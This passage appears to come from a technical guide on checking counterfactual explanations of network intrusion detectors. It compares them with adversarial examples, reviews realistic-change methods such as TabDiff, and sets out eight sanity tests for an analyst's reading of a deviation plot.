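Duration is exactly average in both connections, so it contributes nothing to the difference between their scores and an average record's, and its Shapley value is zero. Yet the search lengthens both connections by 0.50 standard deviations, because a longer duration is one of the ways to lower the score with the least change to the record. A reader could easily take the negative bar to mean that the connection was short.

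The bar can even contradict that reading. If connection A had lasted 0.3 standard deviations longer than average, its duration would have lowered the attack score, with a Shapley value of −0.3. The search would still have lengthened the connection, giving a bar of −0.44.

Connection B has an ordinary count and an extreme error rate, and the Shapley values reflect this. Its deviation bars are identical to A's because the two connections have the same score. To find out what was unusual about a flagged connection, a reader should therefore look at the original values or the Shapley values. The deviation plot shows the smallest edits that would remove the flag.

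*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among features, treats such differences as choices that researchers should report. It states that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and sorts the assumptions into five groups. One group is the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent. Interventional and observational value functions generally agree only if the features are independent. Another group is the reference, the input that a method compares the record with.

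Sarpong and Commey illustrate the role of the reference with the model f = x1 · x2 at the record (1, 1). Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from the reference to the record, gives each feature half the credit if the reference is (0, 0). If the reference is (1, 0), all the credit goes to x2. They regard both results as valid answers to different questions.

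The survey mostly leaves counterfactual explanations aside, but a deviation plot also has a reference, the modified input, which the search chooses separately for each record. For the normal connection on the busy host, the reference was (−0.1, −0.1), although x1 and x2 differ by exactly 1 in every real record.

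## Requiring realistic changes, and what this brings in from the data

The smallest change that alters a classification can produce a record that could never occur, as it did for the invented connection on the busy host. An analyst can restrict the search to realistic records, but the bars then depend on the data as well as the classifier.

### Small changes spread over many features

With equal distance weights, the search changes every feature that a linear classifier uses, in proportion to its coefficient. Suppose a record has a score of 2 and each of d features has a coefficient of 0.5 or −0.5. To bring the score down to zero, the search moves each feature by 4/d standard deviations, which is 1 for 4 features, 0.08 for 49, and 0.005 for the 784 pixels of a small image. The straight-line length of the whole change also shrinks, from 2 with 4 features to 0.57 with 49 and 0.14 with 784.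 The chart for the image would have 784 tiny bars, and a person couldn't describe what they show.

Neural networks can behave similarly. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained one to recognise handwritten digits, then searched for a small change that would make it classify a 9 as a 7. The altered image looked almost identical to the original, yet the network gave 7 a very high probability.

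*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) explains why this happens so often with images. The training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and those of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output is unreliable on such inputs. Tables with a few meaningful columns are less prone to this because their features depend on one another in simpler ways and models trained on them often extrapolate better. Connection records, with several dozen related counts and rates, fall in between.

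Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Freiesleben reports that Szegedy and colleagues placed them in low-probability regions that neither training nor test data cover. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the near-linear behaviour of many networks, which is the effect in the calculation above. Tanay and Griffin replied that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that adversarial examples come from tilted decision boundaries that lie close to the data.

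### Possible values in impossible combinations

Minimum and maximum bounds are not enough to keep changes realistic, because they apply to one feature at a time. Galwaduge and Samarabandu show an attack record with two packets of 581 bytes each, a total length of 1,162 bytes, a duration of three microseconds and a rate of about 667,000 packets per second. The total is the number of packets times their length, and the rate is the number of packets divided by the duration. If a search lowers only the packet rate, say to 100 per second, every value is still within the range of the data, but no traffic could produce the record.

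The bar for packet rate would be correct for the edited row of numbers, but it wouldn't show how the detector treats slower traffic, because any real connection with a lower packet rate would also last longer or have fewer packets.

### Whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing

Wachter and colleagues equated adversarial examples with counterfactuals, but thought that adversarial examples used unsuitable distances and described impossible situations. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept the equivalence but reject both distinctions. Changing a single pixel is often enough to make an image classifier fail. Such a change is sparse and visible, as a good explanation is supposed to be, but it explains nothing. Altered images can also exist in the real world, since some still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed.

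Browne and Swift attribute the difference to what the input features mean to people. The person who receives the explanation can make sense of an income or a grade average, but not the redness of one pixel. On this view, a deviation plot can explain a detector's decision because the detector's designers chose features that people understand, such as duration and failed logins. The same computation on raw bytes would not explain the decision.

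Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different, even though the same search can find both. The first difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. If a classifier is right about every input that has a correct label, the search can still find the nearest input of another class, such as a 9 that looks like a given 3. This classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. The second difference is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose.

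These positions can be reconciled. Browne and Swift are right about the computation, which does not use the true label of the modified input. Freiesleben's distinction depends on that label, so it matters which records the analyst starts from. Marino and colleagues moved a false alarm to "normal". If the altered connection would still have been harmless, the result was a correctly classified record and therefore not an adversarial example in Freiesleben's sense, despite the "adversarial approach" in their title. If an analyst moves a correctly flagged attack to "normal" and the altered traffic would still do damage, the modified input shows how to evade the detector, although the chart can look the same as the one for the false alarm.

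Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when particular methods give identical results. Wachter and colleagues' search minimises (f(x̂) − s)² plus λ times a distance, where s is the target score. For a linear score with coefficients w and squared distance, the change is

δ = (s − f(x0)) w / (‖w‖² + λ)

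where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. DeepFool, a well-known attack, uses the step −f(x0) w / ‖w‖², which is also the smallest change to the boundary with equal distance weights. If s is zero, the two results differ only in length, and they coincide as λ approaches zero. (The paper gives another value for λ, but at that value its own formula misses the target score.) A third method, Carlini and Wagner's attack, moves the record by c·w, so it agrees with the others if the attacker sets c to (s − f(x0)) / ‖w‖². For a linear classifier, then, the explanation and both attacks produce bars in the same proportions.

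Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on neural networks trained on census and criminal justice data. For each method, they ranked the features by how the method changed them, then computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means an identical order.

| Methods compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gradient-based explanation and gradient-based attacks | 0.92 to 0.97 |
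| Explanation and attack that both use a generative model | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| One gradient-based method and one that uses a generative model | 0.63 to 0.74 |

A generative model learns to produce new records that resemble its training data. Whether the search included one affected the ranking of the features much more than whether the method was designed to explain a classifier or to attack it.

### Regularities that people do not recognise

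A change that looks meaningless may still reveal something real about the data. According to Freiesleben, Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples arise from features that predict the class well but are easily disturbed. On this account, the network relies on useful information that people do not, so its classifications of these examples look like mistakes only to people.

*Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (Yeats, Darwin and colleagues, 2024) accepts that classifiers use such fragile features but disputes that people cannot understand them. Yeats and colleagues took 10,000 training images from a collection of small photographs and 10,000 from a collection of house numbers, and used a generative model to alter each image just enough to show a different class. Ordinary classifiers mostly recognised the new class. Classifiers trained to withstand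 small disturbances often kept the old label, and they were more likely to misclassify an unaltered image if its altered versions were close to it. Closeness accounted for 39% of the variation in their confidence on the photographs and 24% on the house numbers. Yeats and colleagues conclude that fragile and meaningful features overlap considerably, though they tested only one type of classifier and one type of attack.

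An odd-looking bar in a deviation plot is not necessarily an error. The detector may have found a pattern that separates attacks from normal traffic throughout the dataset but that no analyst has noticed. If the pattern is only a trace of how a laboratory staged the attacks, restricting the search to realistic records would not remove it, because "realistic" here means similar to the dataset, which contains the trace.

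### Searching with a generative model

The usual remedy is to let a generative model propose the modified inputs. A common type, the variational autoencoder, has an encoder network that compresses a record into a short list of numbers and a decoder network that rebuilds a record from such a list. The search changes these numbers instead of the features, decodes each candidate into a record, and passes that record to the classifier. If the decoder has learned that total length equals the number of packets times their length, the decoded records will keep that relationship.

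Other methods estimate how densely real records fill each region and search only the dense ones, or use a diagram of which features cause which. Altmeyer and colleagues note that methods that add a second model share a drawback, because the task of learning what realistic data look like moves from the classifier to that model.

An invented detector shows how requiring realistic changes affects the bars. It takes two standardised features, packets (p) and bytes (b), and its score is p − 1, so it ignores bytes. The original input is p = 2, b = 2.

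| Search | Modified input (p, b) | Bar for packets | Bar for bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a generative model | (1, 2) | +1 | 0 |
| With a model that learned b = p | (1, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| With a model that learned b = 1 + p/2 | (1, 1.5) | +1 | +0.5 |

The detector is the same in all three rows. The bar for bytes measures only what the generative model learned about the relation between packets and bytes. It helps someone who wants to know what a similar harmless connection would look like, but it is not evidence that the detector responds to bytes.

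Using a generative model also removes the guarantee that no smaller change would have sufficed. Freiesleben gives the example of two modified loan applications that both succeed and differ only in the applicant's sex. If the applicant sees the one in which their sex was changed, sex appears to be a cause of the refusal, although it had no effect on the decision. Similarly, a realistic modified connection can contain changes that were not needed to alter the classifier's decision.

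Requiring realistic changes does not remove a suppressor variable's bar either, because the nearest possible attack to the connection on the busy host is (0.4, −0.6), and reaching it still changes both features equally.

The chart is therefore worth drawing twice, with and without the generative model. A feature that has a bar only in the version with the generative model may have changed just because the others did.

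### Modified inputs connected to the training data

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) proposed a different requirement, that a modified input be justified. An input is justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training record of the same class without crossing a decision boundary. An unjustified input lies in an isolated region that the classifier assigns to the target class but that contains no correctly classified training record.

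To measure how common such pockets are, they found the nearest correctly classified training record of another class for each test record. They then filled the region around the test record, out to that distance, with random points and had the classifier label them. A clustering algorithm linked neighbouring points of the same class into chains. If a group of points did not connect to the nearest training record, they extended the search to more distant training records.

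Depending on the dataset and classifier, 29% to 81% of test records had an unjustified pocket nearby. The highest figure came from data on reoffending, where pockets made up an average of 27% of the points with the other class. Most of the classifiers were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. On housing data, switching from a random forest to a support vector classifier, which draws a smoother boundary, reduced the share of records with a pocket nearby from 63% to 29%.

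A search can miss a nearby pocket. Laugel and colleagues ran three search methods on the most exposed records, those for which pockets made up at least a quarter of the other class's points. Between 63% and 100% of the modified inputs were justified. For Growing Spheres, which looks for the nearest input by straight-line distance, the figure was 63% on a small dataset of iris flowers and 94% on the reoffending data. They treat this as proof that the methods are vulnerable, which is fair, but most results were justified even among these high-risk records.

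A linear classifier such as logistic regression has no isolated pockets, because each class occupies a single connected region. The linear detector that Marino and colleagues trained would therefore pass this test for every record, and only their neural network could fail it. But passing is a weak guarantee, because the path may start from or run through impossible records. For example, a connection with two 581-byte packets and a total length of zero can still count as justified.

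### Plausible and faithful changes

Altmeyer and colleagues call a modified input plausible if it could have come from the real records of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the classifier has learned for that class. When they used a variational autoencoder to turn the 9 into a 7, the result looked much more like a real 7 than the nearest change did. The network gave both images a very high probability of being a 7, so we can't tell from those probabilities which one better represented what it had learned.

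To find out what a classifier has learned about a class, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them to raise the classifier's raw score for the class, adding a little noise at each step. They measure unfaithfulness as a modified input's average distance from the resulting samples, and implausibility as its average distance from real records of the target class. Their own search, ECCCo, uses no second model. It minimizes the distance from the original plus two penalties, one for a low raw score for the target class and one for inputs on which the classifier is uncertain.

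The table gives results for Californian house-price data. The first classifier is an ordinary group of neural networks, and the second is a group trained to generate records as well as classify them. Lower values are better.

| Classifier | Search | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nearest change | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | Variational autoencoder | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
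| Also trained to generate | Nearest change | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Also trained to generate | Variational autoencoder | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Also trained to generate | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

ECCCo came closest to what the ordinary classifier had learned, but its results were the furthest from real records. It did well on both measures when the classifier had also learned to generate records. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible results only when the model has learned a plausible representation of the data, so an implausible result is a sign of a problem with the model.

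The comparison is biased towards ECCCo, which tries to raise the same score that is used to generate the samples for measuring unfaithfulness. Even so, the autoencoder was no less faithful on this measure than the nearest change, and with the second classifier it matched ECCCo. There is therefore little evidence here that a second model makes the results less faithful, though the measure was not designed to detect a bar for a feature the classifier ignores.

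"Faithful" also has a narrower meaning here than usual. An explanation is normally called faithful if it correctly describes how the model computes its output. The nearest change meets that standard because it correctly locates where the classification switches, although the changed input may look nothing like a typical member of the target class. For a linear detector, a "typical member" is undefined unless the features are bounded. Its score for a class keeps rising as the features move in the right direction, so a search for a typical attack would never end.

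### Realistic changes to intrusion records

Galwaduge and Samarabandu tested several of these approaches on three network traffic datasets: UNSW-NB15 (257,499 records), CIC-DDoS-2019 (190,383) and CIC-IDS-2017 (about 2.76 million). For each dataset, they trained neural networks to separate attacks from benign traffic, then tried to change 1,000 attack records so that the network would label them benign. They repeated the test five times.

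Their own method, TabDiff, uses a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct records from versions with random noise added. To explain an attack, TabDiff adds noise to the record, then removes the noise step by step. At each step, the gradient of the classifier's error moves the record towards "benign", while a distance penalty keeps it close to the original. A faster version cuts the 2,500 steps to 250.

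Each cell in the table gives the share of attack records for which the search found at least one valid result, the average number of features changed, and an outlier score. The outlier score compares how crowded the data is around a record with how crowded it is around that record's neighbours. Lower values mean a more typical record.

| Search | UNSW-NB15 (34 features) | CIC-DDoS-2019 (32 features) | CIC-IDS-2017 (49 features) |
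|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (Wachter and colleagues) | 0%; 6.5; 1.25 | 0%; 6.3; 0.72 | 0%; 32.9; 0.57 |
| DiCE (random changes) | 99%; 33.2; 6.82 | 4%; 3.8; 0.74 | 100%; 3.6; 0.15 |
| VCNet (autoencoder trained with the classifier) | 97%; 34.0; 1.59 | 97%; 20.2; 1.05 | 93%; 30.0; 0.40 |
| SCD (an earlier diffusion method) | 80%; 22.6; 0.26 | 100%; 21.0; 0.38 | 100%; 38.4; 0.39 |
| TabDiff | 100%; 19.5; 0.12 | 100%; 22.6; 0.12 | 100%; 34.1; 0.19 |
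| TabDiff, faster version | 100%; 17.9; 0.68 | 99%; 16.3; 0.15 | 100%; 30.7; 0.53 |

Two other methods also found nothing valid on UNSW-NB15. FACE, which looks for a path through dense regions of the data, took more than five minutes per record, and C-CHVAE, which searches with an autoencoder, took 24 seconds. Galwaduge and Samarabandu left both out of the other comparisons because they were too slow. TabDiff took about six seconds on UNSW-NB15, and its faster version took about one.

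The diffusion methods were the most reliable, but they changed many features, which is a drawback for plotting. TabDiff changed 19.5 of the 34 features (57%) on UNSW-NB15 and about 70% on the other two datasets. A generative model rebuilds the whole record, so some of these changes may be small inaccuracies unrelated to the classification. Running the diffusion model without pushing it towards "benign" would show how far each feature moves from the rebuilding alone.

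Realistic results can sometimes be achieved with fewer changes. On CIC-IDS-2017, DiCE succeeded every time with an average of 3.6 changes, and its results had a slightly better outlier score than TabDiff's. But on UNSW-NB15 it changed nearly every feature and produced extreme outliers, so an analyst would need to check its results before relying on them.

The gradient search's complete failure is surprising because it is designed to cross the decision boundary and the classifiers were ordinary neural networks. Galwaduge and Samarabandu interpret the failure as a sign that simple methods are inadequate for network traffic. However, they ran the search from a benchmarking library, so it may also have failed because of unsuitable settings, such as too little weight on the class term. The result is a good reason to check validity, but it is weak evidence against gradient searches in general,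 including the one used for the 2018 plots.

The methods in the comparison also did not all explain the same trained network, and the networks' accuracy on UNSW-NB15 ranged from 85.8% to 89.1%. Some of the differences between methods may therefore come from the networks.

A good average outlier score does not guarantee that each record is possible. Galwaduge and Samarabandu print five modified versions of the attack with two 581-byte packets. The classifier labels three of them benign, including one with a maximum packet length of zero but a total packet length of 77,926 bytes. All five contain one packet and last one microsecond, which would be a rate of a million packets per second, but the listed rate is 0.04. The diffusion model had evidently not learned the arithmetic that connects these columns. An analyst who knows such relations can enforce them by letting the search change only the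 basic quantities and calculating the rest from them.

### Rules from modified records and from real ones

Galwaduge and Samarabandu also used the modified records to write filtering rules. They trained a decision tree, which sorts records through a series of yes-or-no questions, to separate attack records from their modified versions, then turned the paths that led to benign records into rules. For comparison, they trained another tree on the same attacks and real benign records. They did this for two attack types that the classifier had not seen in training.

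For the "Analysis" attack in UNSW-NB15, the rules from modified records used connection state, protocol, variation in packet timing, traffic load and the depth of web requests. The rule from real records used duration, response length and file-transfer logins, among others. The second attack is the denial-of-service flood mentioned earlier, which exploits LDAP, a protocol for looking up directory entries. Its two sets of rules had no feature in common. Galwaduge and Samarabandu take this contrast to mean that modified records give more specific features, which are particular to the attack, while real records give general features that many attacks share.

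The two sets of rules would probably differ even if neither were more specific. The first tree is trained to separate attacks from their modified versions, which are identical to the originals in every feature the search left unchanged. It therefore cannot use those features, even if they separate attacks well from real traffic. The second tree can use them because it is trained to separate attacks from benign traffic.

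The rules do not look especially specific either. One of the LDAP rules accepts traffic as benign only if its protocol number is above 3 and at most 11 and it contains an acknowledgement flag. TCP is protocol 6 and uses such flags, while UDP is protocol 17, so the rule in effect requires benign traffic to use TCP. Any attack over UDP would violate it, but so would harmless UDP traffic, such as most lookups that translate website names into addresses.

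The protocol conditions for the "Analysis" attack are even harder to interpret because the tree received categories as code numbers. One rule accepts protocols with codes from 1 to 46, and the order in which the software numbered the protocols determines which ones fall in that range.

Building the diffusion model requires access to the training data, but deriving the rules afterwards does not, which Galwaduge and Samarabandu count as an advantage.

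Testing for specificity would require applying both sets of rules to several types of attack and to real benign traffic, then counting how much of each they block. Galwaduge and Samarabandu did not measure this. They say in their abstract that the rules can filter out attacks effectively, but in their discussion they say that evaluating this is out of scope.

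## Tests to run before accepting a reading

Marino and colleagues relied on agreement with expert expectation, which is weak support for a reading. An analyst can get stronger support from eight tests, ordered here from least to most work. Tests 1 to 4 need only the trained detector and some labelled records, test 5 repeats the search, and tests 6 to 8 need additional models.

### An invented detector to practise on

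Suppose that a detector flags a connection when

count − 2 × duration > 100

with duration in seconds. The analyst who has to explain it does not know this formula. In the training data, count has a standard deviation of 100 and duration has one of 500 seconds. The analyst runs the detector on 10,000 normal connections and gets 200 false alarms, all for connections that lasted zero seconds.

Changing duration by one standard deviation moves the left-hand side by 1,000, compared with 100 for count. With equal distance weights, the duration bar is therefore ten times as long as the count bar. For a false alarm with a count of 131, the search lengthens the connection to 15.35 seconds and lowers the count to 130.69. A reader of this chart is likely to conclude that the detector treats zero duration as suspicious.

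### Test 1: Run the modified records through the detector

The search works on standardised numbers, but real traffic is measured in seconds and whole connections, so the analyst converts each modified record back to its original units. The analyst then rounds every feature that can only take whole numbers and runs the result through the same software that prepares live traffic for the detector. The detector should then assign the target class to every record.

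The modified record above fails because it rounds to a count of 131 and a duration of 15 seconds, which gives 131 − 30 = 101, so the detector still flags it. The search stops right at the decision boundary, where slight rounding can undo the result. A duration of 16 seconds would have been enough. The usual remedy is to extend the search a little past the boundary, then exclude any records that still fail and report how many there were.

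A failure is more serious for a yes-or-no feature. If returning a fractional "logged_in" value to 0 makes the detector flag the record again, the new classification depended on a value the feature cannot really take, so the chart cannot support any statement about logins.

### Test 2: Count the passed records that share the value

If zero duration were suspicious in itself, the detector would flag a large share of zero-duration connections. One table of normal connections, including those the detector passed, is enough to check this.

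| Normal connections | Count of 100 or less | Count above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero seconds | 8,600, all passed | 200, all flagged |
| Longer than zero seconds | 1,160, all passed | 40, all passed |

The detector passed 8,600 of the 8,800 zero-second connections, or 97.7%, so the reading fails as a general rule. (The zero-duration claim about the 2018 detectors fails in the same way.) Duration may still matter, since the false-alarm rate is 2.3% for zero-second connections and zero for longer ones. The chart left out a condition, which the table suggests is a high count. Among connections with a count above 100, the detector flagged all those that lasted zero seconds and none of the others.

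The narrower reading is that the detector flags zero-second connections if their count is above 100. But the analyst found this condition by looking through these same records, and with dozens of features to try, some condition will always appear to fit. The reading needs checking on other records.

### Test 3: Draw the plain difference between the groups

For this test, the analyst subtracts the average of the target class from the average of the flagged records, feature by feature, and draws the result beside the deviation plot. The second chart needs no search and no access to the detector's scores. Suppose that the false alarms have an average count of 140, while normal connections have an average count of 25 and last 60 seconds on average. In standard deviations, the two charts show:

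| Chart | Count | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation plot | +0.004 | −0.040 |
| False alarms minus normal average | +1.15 | −0.12 |

The signs agree, so the plain differences already show that the false alarms have high counts and short durations. The detector may also treat these traits as suspicious, but the chart can't distinguish that from a pattern in the data. The ranking differs, so the deviation plot does add information there, which may reflect the detector or only the distance weights. Test 5 can help distinguish the two. A bar whose sign is the opposite of the plain difference also deserves a closer look, because the feature may be a suppressor variable.

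Comparing an explanation with the output of a method that uses no model can cast doubt on the explanation method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using any classifier. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. The edges often coincided with the parts of the object that a person would expect the classifier to use, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that this invites confirmation bias. For a table of connections, the equivalent comparison is with the plain difference, which also uses no model.

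### Test 4: Change the named feature alone

The deviation plot comes from changing several features together in records chosen for having been flagged. A direct test is to take fresh records, change only the feature in the reading, and count the classifications that flip. It should include records of each kind that the reading covers. For the invented detector, the results are:

| Fresh records | New duration | Classifications that flip |
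|---|---|---|
| 1,000 normal connections longer than zero seconds, all passed | 0 seconds | 30 |
| 100 zero-second false alarms | 50 seconds | 90 |
| 500 zero-second attacks, all flagged, with counts above 200 | 50 seconds | 0 |

If zero duration were enough to raise an alarm, the first row would show close to 1,000 flips. It does not, so the broad reading fails again, and this time the result does not depend on how duration varies with other features.

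The results support the narrower reading. The 30 connections that flipped were exactly those with a count above 100, though with 30 flips in 30 trials, the true flip rate could still be as low as about 90%. In the second row, the ten that did not flip had counts above 200. The analyst can now write: "This detector flags zero-second connections with a count above 100. If the count is no higher than 200, a duration of 50 seconds prevents the alarm." This is correct, although the analyst still doesn't know the formula. The third row shows that the same change would not have hidden any of these attacks.

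As a control, the analyst should make a change of similar size to a feature that has no bar. If this flips as many records as changing the named feature did, the detector is sensitive to almost any edit, and the named feature has no special influence.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on photographs in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021). They used existing models to outline every occurrence of a concept, such as grass, in a standard image collection, then used style transfer to change the appearance of only the outlined area. When they transformed the grass, one classifier's accuracy on pictures of croquet balls dropped by 25%, but its accuracy on collies did not change. Collies are often photographed on grass too, so the statement that the classifier "relies on grass" would have been too broad, like the one about zero duration.

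The replacement value also matters. For pictures of damselflies, making the plants "floral" reduced accuracy by 15% more than making them "snowy". An analyst should therefore try several durations, since a single one might not reach the point where the classification changes.

In another part of their work, Santurkar and colleagues excluded cases where the changed concept was essential to the label, such as altering the dog in a picture of a poodle. The same problem arises with traffic. If the count of a flood is lowered far enough, it is no longer a flood, and a detector that then passes it has made no mistake.

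The reported loss of accuracy is a net figure. If 50 records become wrong and 50 others become right, accuracy stays the same although 100 classifications changed, so it is better to count each direction separately. The figures for single classes may also be based on few images. The collection has about 50 test images per class, and if the figures come from those, the drop for croquet balls is at most a dozen images.

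An edited record is still not a real connection. Santurkar and colleagues also reproduced an attack in which sticking a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on a household object makes a classifier label the object an iPod. The edit was physical, so the picture showed something that can actually occur. An intrusion detector could be tested in a similar way by generating longer connections on a test network and letting the other features change as they naturally would. This takes more work than editing a column, but it is the right test for a reading about traffic.

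### Test 5: Vary the distance weights and bounds

The weights and bounds can change which bar is longest, so the analyst repeats the search under several reasonable settings, chosen before seeing any results. These might include another measure of spread, absolute instead of squared changes, and wider or narrower bounds. A claim about which feature is most important should hold under all of them.

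For the invented detector, the ranking of duration and count depends on how the standard deviation of duration is computed. That standard deviation is 500 seconds only because a few sessions last for hours. Suppose that capping durations at one minute before computing it reduces it to 25 seconds. One standard deviation of duration then moves the left-hand side of the formula by 50 instead of 1,000, and the count bar becomes twice as long as the duration bar, even though the detector has not changed. The signs are the same under both settings, so the analyst can still say that short duration and high count both contribute, but not that duration matters more.

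The narrower reading from test 4 is unaffected because it gives durations in seconds and involves no measure of distance.

### Test 6: Retrain with other random seeds

Training software randomly chooses a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training records, and a number called the seed determines these choices. To test whether a reading holds for more than one network, the analyst trains perhaps ten with the same design and data but different seeds, confirms that they are about equally accurate, and draws a chart for each. The charts should cover only records that all ten networks flag, since otherwise the charts would describe different connections.

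Equal accuracy is no guarantee that the charts will match. Suppose that two error rates have the same value in every record. One detector uses only the first, another uses only the second, and a third uses half of each:

| Detector's use of the two rates | Bar for the first rate | Bar for the second rate |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Half of each | 1 | 1 |

The bars show the deviations for a record whose score must fall by 1, with all features weighted equally in the distance. The three detectors' charts differ even though they give the same score to every real record, so measuring accuracy cannot distinguish them. Features in real traffic data are rarely exact copies, but a network can similarly divide its weights among closely related rates in different ways without changing its scores much.

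Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found a related problem with image classifiers. They adjusted a classifier of ovarian follicles in many slightly different ways to stop it from using a misleading feature, the follicle's size. Among the 20 versions with the best validation scores, some with similar validation scores had noticeably different test scores when every combination of class and size counted equally. A few did worse than the unadjusted classifier. The versions differed in settings as well as seeds, and the comparison did not involve counterfactuals, but it does show that a validation score can be a poor guide to what a model has learned.

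If the charts disagree, the reading may still be correct for the network in use, but the analyst should write "this network" and avoid general statements about detectors trained on the same data. A linear classifier usually reaches nearly the same coefficients whatever the seed, so retraining it on different random samples of the records is more informative.

### Test 7: Randomise the weights, then the labels

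A chart meant to show what a detector has learned should change when that learning is erased. In the first of two tests based on this idea, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and drew the explanation again for the same input. They did this to each layer separately, and also cumulatively from the output back to the input, which took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large network.

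In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, because shuffling removes the relationship between images and labels. If an explanation of a CT scan classifier stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot have been explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

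They compared explanations by rank correlation, which is 1 if two explanations put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it once with the signs and once with absolute values. The methods behaved very differently when the weights were random:

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with the pixel | The map changes |
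| GradCAM | From the gradient at a late layer of the network | The map changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values discarded on the way back | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | Product of GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation | Almost none |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Roughly the gradient times the pixel's own value | The signs change, but the outline of the object remains |

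The last row shows why both correlations are worth calculating. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird in the picture. Multiplying a black pixel's value of zero by any gradient gives zero, so the shape of a digit on a black background survives even if the gradient is pure noise. Shuffled labels had a similar effect, and an analyst could have mistaken the resulting maps for legitimate explanations.

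Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactual searches, but one can work out the result for a simple linear case. They point out that the gradient of a linear model is its coefficients, so new coefficients give a new explanation. With equal distance weights and no bounds, a linear detector's deviations are proportional to its coefficients, so the plot changes with them and also passes the test.

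Unequal distance weights can make the charts of two unrelated detectors look alike, because each bar is proportional to the coefficient divided by its weight. Suppose that two detectors have unrelated, normally distributed coefficients, and that the analyst uses the same weights for both. If the weights commonly differ by a factor of ten or more (a standard deviation of 1 in their base-ten logarithms), the logarithms of the two detectors' bar lengths would still have a correlation of about 0.8.

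Bounds on feature values cause the opposite problem, since they can preserve the signs. Duration can't be negative, so the duration bar of a zero-second connection is never positive, even for a detector with random weights. A fair comparison of signs should include only features that could have either increased or decreased.

A detector with random weights may already classify a false alarm as normal, which leaves nothing to search for. The analyst should therefore compare charts only for records that both the trained and the random detector place outside the target class, and repeat the test with several sets of random weights.

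If the ranking hardly changes when the classifier's weights are randomised, it comes from the settings or the records, and the reading has no support. A changed ranking is weaker evidence about the reading. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports a rank correlation near zero after randomising just the last layer, and suggests that random weights may make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. So a chart can change because the search has become erratic, whether or not the original was right.

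The randomisation test cannot establish that a map shows what the model sees, because a method can depend on the weights and still describe them wrongly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nevertheless takes a low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) concludes more safely that a method whose maps stay the same will not help anyone debug a model.

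The results of test 6 provide a baseline. If ten properly trained networks agree with one another no more than they agree with random ones, training has contributed little to the ranking.

### Test 8: Plant a known rule

With a real detector, nobody knows for certain which rules it has learned. The last test gets around this by creating a detector with at least one known rule:

1. Add a yes-or-no column, "tag", to the training data. Set it to 1 in 98% of denial-of-service records and 2% of normal ones.
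2. Train a new detector of the same design on these data.
3. Confirm that it has learned the rule by switching the tag alone in fresh records and counting the flips.
4. Collect normal records that have the tag and that the detector flags, then draw their deviation plot with the usual settings.

The tag should have a long positive bar. If step 3 shows that the detector ignores the tag, a missing bar is not an error in the chart. If the detector does use the tag and the bar is missing, the method cannot be relied on to reveal rules of this kind, and a missing bar in the original chart is only weak evidence that the detector ignores that feature. The distance weights are a likely cause, because switching a yes-or-no feature adds much more distance than slightly changing the duration. The test is worth repeating with a weaker rule, a rarer tag, and a tag assigned at random, which should have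 no bar.

Delzer and Bender used planted rules to compare five ways of correcting image classifiers. They called a misleading feature that predicts the label a confounder, and used five sets of images:

- Squares: computer-generated images in which the class depends on the brightness of a small square and the confounder is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: photographs of celebrities, with a watermark that is bolder or fainter depending on the class.
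- Blond: the same photographs, sorted by hair colour, with the person's sex as the confounder.
- Camelyon17: tissue samples with or without cancer, from two hospitals whose images have different tints.
- Follicles: the ovarian follicles mentioned above, where the link between size and class occurs naturally.

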